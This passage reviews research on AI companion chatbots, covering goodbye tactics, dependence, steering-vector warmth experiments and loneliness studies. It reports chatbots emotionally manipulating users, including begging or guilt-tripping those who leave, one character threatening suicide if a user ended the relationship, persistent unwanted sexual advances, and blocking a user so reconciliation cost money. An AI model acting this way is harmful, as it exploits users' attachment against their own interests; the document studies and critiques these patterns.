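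However, the analysis attributed only a small part of the extra engagement to curiosity, about 6 or 7 seconds and 0.3 messages. The same tactic had added 82 seconds and more than three messages in the first experiment. Perhaps many people simply waited for the promised remark, as they would if a friend said the same thing. People also rated their feelings after the conversation, so the time they had spent could have influenced their ratings.

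De Freitas has since reported that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they sense an intent to manipulate them. If this holds outside the experiment, users who learn to recognise the trick may be better protected from it.

### What manipulation costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. Each read a goodbye and one reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. They also rated the company's legal responsibility.

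The average intention to quit was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint message, 70 after the begging message and 60 after the pressure to respond. People who read the restraint or begging message were also about twice as inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued, although their average was still below 40 out of 100.

The other two tactics did not significantly change the intention to quit compared with the neutral reply. It was 48 after "You're leaving already?" and 43 after the promise of "one more thing". The tactic that had kept people longest in the first experiment therefore did the company no measurable harm in this one, which makes it especially tempting to use.

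De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. In the experiment, however, participants rated all five messages, including the promise of "one more thing", as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they did notice something but may not have minded it very much.

These were intentions about an imaginary app, and people often keep using products that annoy them. But one participant in the first experiment, unprompted, posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". Another participant said that it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

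### Beyond a single session

The participants in these experiments were paid, had no history with the chatbot, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. They took part in only one session and could stay for at most ten more minutes. The first two experiments show that one message can briefly delay people who are leaving, but not that it can make someone lose a night's sleep or open the app again the next day. The last experiment suggests that the harsher messages make people less likely to open the app again.

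An attached user could react quite differently. De Freitas expects these appeals to work better on users who are more attached, but someone who has heard "You're leaving already?" every night for a year might no longer notice it.

The audit's conversations were also short, with only four exchanges before the goodbye. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer ones by having ten language models play companions. Another model played the user and tried to provoke one of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control. The share of conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven.

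A longer conversation has more chances to go wrong, so the increase doesn't show that later replies are more dangerous than earlier ones. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being harmful, about 51% of the seven-exchange conversations would contain at least one harmful reply, and the actual figure is much lower. The increase does show that a short test can miss many failures.

The rate also differed greatly between models. With seven exchanges, it was 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for Qwen3-32B. An app's behaviour could therefore change a lot when the company switches models, so the rates in the 2025 audit may no longer be accurate.

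### Cancelling and deleting

Closing an app for the night is different from leaving it for good. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had a researcher use five popular companion apps in November 2025, from signing up to cancelling a subscription. The apps were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Only Replika had also been in the earlier audit.

When the researcher told each chatbot about a plan to unsubscribe and delete the app, most replied with sadness or asked for an explanation. Linky's chatbot asked, "Why would you do that?", and Nomi's wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" These single messages can't show how often each app does this, but a new user can get such a reply without trying to provoke it.

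Rauh and colleagues also noticed that the characters claimed a connection with the user very soon after meeting. This makes the characters' later sadness seem less strange. If Tomas has called Dana his dearest friend since the first evening, his hurt when she leaves at least fits the story.

Other obstacles had little to do with conversation. The researchers found that four of the five apps, all except Nomi, lacked clear information about how to unsubscribe. Closing a chat in HiWaifu brought up a suggestion to talk to similar characters. All five apps had features to bring people back regularly, such as daily rewards, notifications or messages that expressed worry about a user who had been away. Many ordinary games and shopping apps have similar features, but they usually can't send messages that claim to worry about the user.

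### When the user is in love

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI that began when they were between 18 and 25. None of the research described above followed people who were deeply attached to a companion. Thirteen participants also took part in a diary study, sharing parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could often read what the chatbot had written instead of relying on participants' memories. Six of the 16 had formed their relationship with a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, not with a companion app.

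Several participants described chatbots that seemed to need care. When one man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman who used the app Maoxiang said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. She kept swearing that she did, but he "just wouldn't believe me". Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions, which fits the theory of caregiving-system capture better than the experiment with Jessie does.

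The chatbots also escalated relationships. One woman's chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what this meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes. Another companion took its user to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed to her. Some users welcomed these advances, but others complained about sexual advances that continued after they objected.

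A few companions presented themselves as more understanding than the people in the user's life. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. A human friend might say the same, and this is much milder than telling her to avoid her parents. Another woman's companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, but added that she would always have it.

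The most serious case involved a 21-year-old woman and a character that another user had created on Character.AI. The character came from a book she didn't know, in which he had a mental illness. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to break up, the chatbot wrote that it would kill itself if she left. The relationship ended, but she said the threat had frightened her and she was scared to try another one.

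This threat may have come from the character's background rather than from any attempt by the company to keep her as a user, but she could not easily have known that. She was frightened even though she knew he wasn't a real person, so a warning that the character is fictional would not have prevented the harm.

### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker classify these behaviours as "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define them as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships", so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Such patterns are older than chatbots. Examples include a shopping website where the button for refusing a discount is labelled "No, I want to disappoint you", and a children's game in which a friendly character pushes the player to do something.

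In the clearest example from the interviews, one woman's AI boyfriend would get angry during arguments and block her. Winning him back quickly used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay to continue making up with him. The company could therefore profit from her wish to repair the relationship.

In most of the other cases, the benefit to the company is less clear. The interviews and screenshots show what the chatbots wrote and how users felt, but not whether anyone designed the behaviour or whether it made money. The suicide threat, for instance, seems to have put a user off AI relationships altogether. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports, especially for general-purpose assistants that weren't built for romance.

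The variety of platforms in the sample makes it unlikely that one badly made app is responsible. But a sample like this can only show that something happens, not how often. The researchers recruited people on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some because they had posted publicly about their experiences. They also asked directly about conflicts and let participants choose which parts of their chats to share. People with calm or boring AI relationships had less reason to volunteer and less to report.

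The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these messages kept anyone in a relationship for longer. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later to look up her old chats for the researchers, the companion told her it had missed her.

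## Does repeated use create dependence?

Using a chatbot every day isn't in itself a sign of dependence, since people also listen to the same radio programme every morning. The worry is that someone might keep coming back after most of the pleasure has gone. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can stay strong as liking fades. A gambler, for example, may feel a strong urge to play slot machines while enjoying each visit less than the last.

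In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to a chatbot for four weeks. The study is one of the most careful experiments so far on whether a chatbot's friendliness makes people attached to it. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the earlier paper on "social reward hacking".

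### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The researchers needed chatbots that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour and in as little else as possible. They changed the model's internal calculations rather than adding written instructions such as "be warm", because a participant could undo those instructions by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool.

To choose its next word, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and added another list of numbers to the activations at one of the intermediate layers:

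new activations = h + λv

Here h is the original list, v is the added list, called a steering vector, and λ (lambda) sets its strength. If h began with 0.2 and 1.0, and v with 0.4 and −0.1, a λ of 0.5 would change the first two numbers to 0.4 and 0.95. A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative λ pushes it in the opposite direction.

The researchers found v using about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair invited a relationship, for instance through humour, simulated emotion or claims of similar experiences, and the other avoided one. They then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If Dana said she'd had a bad day, the warmest version might answer, "Oh no, I've had days like that too! Tell me everything", while the coldest might list four ways to reduce stress.

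A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ increased and that its replies stayed coherent. But the model's score on standard sycophancy tests also rose, from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5 (the main trials used a slightly narrower range of λ). Sycophancy may therefore explain some of the effects attributed to warmth.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of a chatbot, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the four weeks.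 A second group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

### What changed over four weeks

The table compares the two warm versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). All ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
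| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
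| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

After the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people liked the warm chatbots less and the cold ones a little more. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm personality after a month.

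Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, and this change was faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a good human relationship, in which the early excitement also fades but the two people come to understand each other better.

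Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (a λ of 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. With drugs, by contrast, a larger dose usually produces more dependence. A company that wanted attached users would apparently do better with a moderately friendly chatbot than with a very warm one.

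Commercial chatbots seem to have been moving towards that moderate level. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28. They describe this as closest to the dose with the most impact. That is a little generous, since 0.28 is about halfway between the unsteered model and the peak. The scores cover one reply per prompt, so they don't show how these models behave over a month of conversation.

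Giving the chatbot a memory made surprisingly little difference. People noticed it, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, and its other effects were mostly small or absent. With memory, people saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and thought AI seemed slightly more conscious (4.5 points).

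This fits poorly with Namvarpour and colleagues' theory that a shared past helps make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. People may mistake warmth for memory, since even among those whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Summaries of a few weeks of short chats may also matter much less than years of shared history.

Chatbots seem to change users' beliefs about AI consciousness only after repeated contact. A month after a single session, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were no more likely than the others to think that AI is conscious. Four weeks of conversations did shift this belief, although most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious.

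Warm conversations did not make people measurably healthier or less healthy than cold ones. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was significant. Warm conversations improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month.

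People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit more than they caused direct harm.

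### One more person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted trend lines to each participant's ratings. They used ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was to measure "liking", and weekly ratings of sadness about the end of the week to measure "wanting". Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without growing sadder. The remaining 23% grew sadder while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a sign that dependency is forming.

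Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will show this last pattern. The estimate comes with an odds ratio of 1.28, which is easier to understand as percentages. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The reported figures fit a baseline of about 21% of people showing the pattern with a cold chatbot:

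- The odds with a cold chatbot are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
- The odds with a warm chatbot are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
- The share of people with a warm chatbot is 0.340 / 1.340 = 25.4%.

The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one person in 23, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If only 5% of people showed the pattern with a cold chatbot, the same odds ratio would raise the share to 6.3%, or one more person in 76.

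About a fifth of people showed the supposed sign of dependency with a chatbot that the researchers had made deliberately cold. Some of them may have become dependent on it, but I think most probably showed the pattern for other reasons, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend line. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count.

The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase. This is reasonable when a theory predicts an increase, but it makes the result look stronger than a two-sided test would. The p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, at the usual threshold for significance.

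The evidence is firmer for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, the combination that most resembles real companionship. The odds ratio of 1.70 implies that roughly 27% of people in this group showed the pattern, compared with 18% of those who debated policy with a cold chatbot. The result would easily pass a two-sided test.

### Is sadness the same as wanting?

The study measured wanting with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People can agree with this without feeling any drive to start another conversation.

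The timing of the sadness is another reason for caution. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both daily access to the chatbot and a regular paid task. Each person gave only four weekly ratings, so a jump in the last one could easily tilt the trend line upwards.

Wanting should affect what people do, but the trial's fixed schedule gave participants little chance to chat more than required. The researchers tested behaviour once, at the end, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 versus 36 out of 100).

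The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after four weeks as after a single session (about 44% of people compared with 28%). This suggests that people grow more attached with time, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Both groups came from the same pool, yet people willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from those who signed up for one session. The comparisons between warm and cold versions don't have this problem, and they showed no significant overall difference in goodbyes, partly because people also often said goodbye to the coldest version.

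The increased interest in future companionship is closer to wanting, but it is also only an intention. Most people in the word-games trial had stopped using Replika when researchers checked after the payments ended. Kirk and colleagues' trial therefore gives good evidence that a warm chatbot increases several feelings associated with attachment, but weaker evidence that those feelings become a habit people struggle to break.

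The trial may also provide evidence about manipulation. Each week, the chatbots discussed moral dilemmas with participants and talked to them about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish those results separately. They could show whether people are easier to persuade after weeks with a warm chatbot, which the experiments with strangers couldn't test.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

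*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit, and paid them $100 for finishing. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. People who found it dull or unpleasant may have been more likely to drop out.

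Each participant used the chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Some received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with an average of 109 people in each. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

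The assigned versions and topics had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it tended to be more dependent on it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that problematic use among Replika users was associated with loneliness, trust and seeing the chatbot as a person.

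An earlier account of the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reported that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, once the analysis held usage time constant. The later finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on. Participants decided how long to chat after being assigned a version, so comparing people with similar usage times can undo the balance that random assignment created.

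On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. We can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Phang and colleagues say they would add a comparison group if they ran the study again.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is also hard to interpret. The correlation between usage time and the change in socialising was −0.22, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Long chats might replace time with friends, but people with fewer friends might also have more time to chat, and a bad month could lead someone to chat more and socialise less.

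Differences in design may explain why a warmer personality increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, while this ChatGPT trial found no similar effect. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, whereas Fang and colleagues compared an engaging voice with a professional one. The ChatGPT trial also had about half as many people, so it could more easily miss a small effect. Its questionnaire measured emotional dependence, which is more serious than the sadness measured in the other trial.

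### ChatGPT's heaviest users

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside an experiment. They had a language model check more than three million conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as users expressing affection or replies using pet names. No human read the conversations. The checks can be wrong, and there are more chances for error in long conversations.

The study compared "power users" of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with randomly chosen users. Each power user had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

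Emotional use was concentrated in a small part of an already unusual group. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most signs of emotional use appeared in fewer than 1% of the typical person's conversations. Only about the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A study of average ChatGPT users could easily miss these people.

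The study followed power users for up to three months, and most showed little change or a slight decline in signs of dependence. A small number showed more signs over time, and others showed fewer. If daily use steadily made people dependent, the signs should have become more common. However, these people were already heavy users when the study began, so it would have missed any attachment that had formed earlier.

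In this analysis's preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common with voice as with text. In the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, there was no clear difference. Voice therefore probably doesn't make people that much more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation seem to choose voice. Similarly, people who are inclined to become dependent may choose long conversations.

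### From routine tasks to emotional support

Dependence could also begin in people who are not looking for a companion. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who started using AI in 2023 for small jobs like calculating the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with "Theodore", a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. She said she had not set out to find a companion and "it just kind of happened".

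Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that repeated use is a common route to emotional dependence. Suppose Dana asks an assistant to help with a tense email to her manager and mentions that she has been dreading work. The assistant replies sympathetically, and she feels better. Next time she is upset, she opens the app instead of ringing her sister, who may be busy or judge her. Each good experience makes her more likely to choose the AI again, which Shi and colleagues call path dependence. Dana might also get less practice at confiding in people.

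Decent evidence supports the first step. Among the people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who had used AI for companionship or support, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% a dedicated companion. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that emotional support makes up about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude, which is a small share of a very large number of conversations.

The second step goes back to data from the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial, who said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

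| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything the participant liked | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Practical | Negligible | Negligible |

Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary exposure is enough to redirect people towards AI. But the largest change occurred in the group that the researchers had told to discuss personal matters every day, so those people did not start doing so on their own. The group assigned practical topics, which most resembles people who use an assistant only for work, hardly changed. The best support for the conclusion comes from the people who could talk about anything, because their preferences shifted even though nobody steered them towards discussing their feelings.

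A changed preference is also different from dependence. Someone who finds a good plumber will call the same one next time, and Dana may simply have learned that the assistant gives decent advice at midnight. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic on emotional dependence in the same trial, so preferences can apparently shift without a detectable rise in dependence. Participants also said only whom they would prefer to talk to, and the trial did not measure whom they turned to afterwards.

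### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Much of the disagreement about dependence concerns what the word should mean. The psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that these studies show neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

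In classic attachment theory, a person's bond with someone counts as attachment only if they want to stay close to that someone, turn to them when distressed, feel distressed when separated from them and use them as a "secure base", a source of confidence for exploring the rest of life. Problematic use involves something different, such as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. A person can therefore be attached without being addicted, as most children are attached to their parents.

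The trials don't overturn this conclusion. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, and their questions about reliance come fairly close to measuring whether people turned to the chatbot when distressed. But they did not test whether the chatbot served as a secure base, and because participants used it on a fixed schedule, the trial couldn't show whether anyone had lost control of their use. Fang and colleagues measured problematic use, but it was linked to how much people chose to chat, not to anything the researchers had assigned.

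But the review doesn't show that attachment or addiction never happens. It covers only 12 studies, some of them about robots or older scripted chatbots, and doesn't claim to include every relevant study. The original search records were also lost, so the selection had to be reconstructed. A lack of proof in a small and mixed set of studies is weak evidence about the heaviest users of today's companions. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed about their AI relationships might well meet several criteria for attachment.

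Other researchers think addiction is a useful framework anyway. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, and its hypothesis still needs testing. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) takes a middle position, noting that some users' reactions to losing a chatbot feature resemble withdrawal, even if a doctor could not diagnose an addiction.

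The question is hard to answer partly because researchers use the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, quotes a definition of addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. That definition makes attachment part of addiction, whereas Impram and Szabo treat the two as separate. A study described in Petrova's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (2025) found that users' bonds were based more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection, which suggests that someone could have trouble stopping without being especially attached.

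The most direct evidence that some people can't stop comes from their own accounts. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components of behavioural addiction:

- Salience means that the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification is using it to change how one feels.
- Tolerance is needing more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal is distress when it is unavailable.
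- Conflict is the damage it does to relationships or other goals, or the struggle a person has with herself over it.
- Relapse is going back to it after trying to stop.

Researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction in 318 posts by teenagers about chatbots, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. Some had given up a chatbot only to return days or weeks later. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use. They identified three types of chatbot addiction, which need different recovery strategies, according to Petrova's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (2026). These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't be used to estimate how common addiction is, because the researchers looked for people with a problem.

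*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether signs of addiction depend on the role a chatbot plays. The researchers extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities and sorted them into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. They inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote and did not diagnose anyone.

Chatbots acting as romantic partners were most often linked to mood modification (38%), and also to strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more typical of coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), although users also credited these roles with practical benefits like personal growth. If that is right, a chatbot that helps someone plan her week could disrupt her life more than one that acts as her romantic partner.

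These figures may overstate dependence, however. Using a chatbot to feel better counts as mood modification, but people use music and long walks for the same purpose. The researchers also relabelled tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", which blurs the distinction Impram and Szabo want to keep. And people may turn to an AI coach because their work or relationships are already going badly, in which case the disruption came before the chatbot.

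## Does AI companionship improve or reduce well-being?

People can depend on an AI companion and still be better off for having it, as they can with a friend. In experiments lasting up to a week, chatting with a companion relieved loneliness. In surveys, however, people who use chatbots for companionship tend to report lower well-being than people who use them for other reasons. These findings could both be true, because the studies differ in the people they cover, the comparisons they make and their timescales.

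### Relief from loneliness

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a claim they had heard from Replika's chief executive and investors, that lonely people use the app and feel less lonely as a result. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of five activities.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
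|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human did, with both lowering scores by about 7 points. In an article for To Vima, the researchers gave the drops as 20 percentage points for the companion and 19 for the human, but those figures match the drops as percentages of the starting scores.

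The human in this comparison was a stranger from the same website for paid online tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether talking to Tomas would help Dana more than calling her sister. The experiment is also weak evidence that a companion reduces loneliness more than YouTube does. Loneliness fell a little in the YouTube group too, and the researchers mainly tested whether it changed within each group, not whether it changed more in one group than another. They excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a check question, although the results were similar with those people included.

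In another experiment, 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group of 362 only answered questions about loneliness. The chatbot group's average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, and the drop was significant every day. After their sessions, these people were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

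However, the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next session. The chatbot group's loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before chatting, no better than the control group's 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among people who never chatted. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily questions themselves caring.

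To find out why companions help, the researchers gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that helped only with grammar, unit conversion and arithmetic.

People also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, as if it understood them and responded with empathy. The average was 71 out of 100 for the companion and 25 for the assistant. In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6 of the 6.6 points by which the companion outperformed the assistant. How competent the chatbot seemed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, mattered less. But people rated the chatbot and their loneliness together after the chat, so feeling less lonely could have made the chatbot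 seem like a better listener.

Asking people about loneliness before a chat might also have prompted them to report an improvement afterwards, so in a final experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 after the companion and 36.9 after the very limited chatbot. This makes it less likely that asking beforehand produced the earlier result. However, the comparison may exaggerate the companion's benefit, because fifteen minutes with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything except grammar and sums could frustrate people enough to make them lonelier.

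PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports some evidence from a more demanding comparison, in which loneliness fell more among students who used Replika than among students who did standard psychological support activities. Still, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger used the phrase "momentary relief from loneliness" about De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, and it describes their result well.

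### Are companion users less happy?

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who already used the companion app Character.AI. Of these users, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". AI models classified 80% of the donated chats as involving emotional and social support. This figure is probably too high, because the models seem to have counted some fiction as support. In one example from the supplement, a user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength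 to carry on a legacy during a conflict.

The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored lower than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons. The coefficient was −0.48, about the same as the gap between single users and users in a relationship (−0.47). Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's own descriptions or from their chats.

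More intensive use, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being overall (a coefficient of 0.27). But besides time, the intensity scale measures whether people are proud of using chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, so a high score could partly reflect enthusiasm. The positive association did not appear in the analysis of donated chats.

Zhang and colleagues also report that companionship goes with lower well-being especially when people use chatbots intensively or confide in them a lot. Their coefficients show that these two patterns are different:

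- For people with other main reasons, the coefficient for intensity was 0.30. For companionship users it was lower by 0.31, which leaves 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01.
- For self-disclosure, the same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30.

Among companionship users, heavier use was not associated with higher or lower well-being. The gap between them and other users widened with heavier use because, among the other users, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. Companionship users who confided more had lower well-being. Both results depend on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason, and neither was significant when the researchers identified companionship users from people's own descriptions instead.

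### Which came first?

The study was cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured everything at one point in time. Chatbots might make people unhappy, but unhappy people might also be more likely to seek them out. A third factor, such as a divorce, could cause both the unhappiness and the chatbot use.

Companion use could be associated with lower well-being even if companions helped everyone who used them. Suppose that lonely people all use companions and score 3.5 on a well-being scale, but would score 3 without them, while everyone else uses none and scores 5. A survey would find that companion users score 1.5 points lower than other people, even though companions raised their scores by half a point.

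Among conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were presumably unhappy before they started using the app. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but it couldn't adjust for how happy people had been beforehand. The size of the association also depends on which other variables are included. It was −0.22 with the number of close friends and relatives included and intensity left out.

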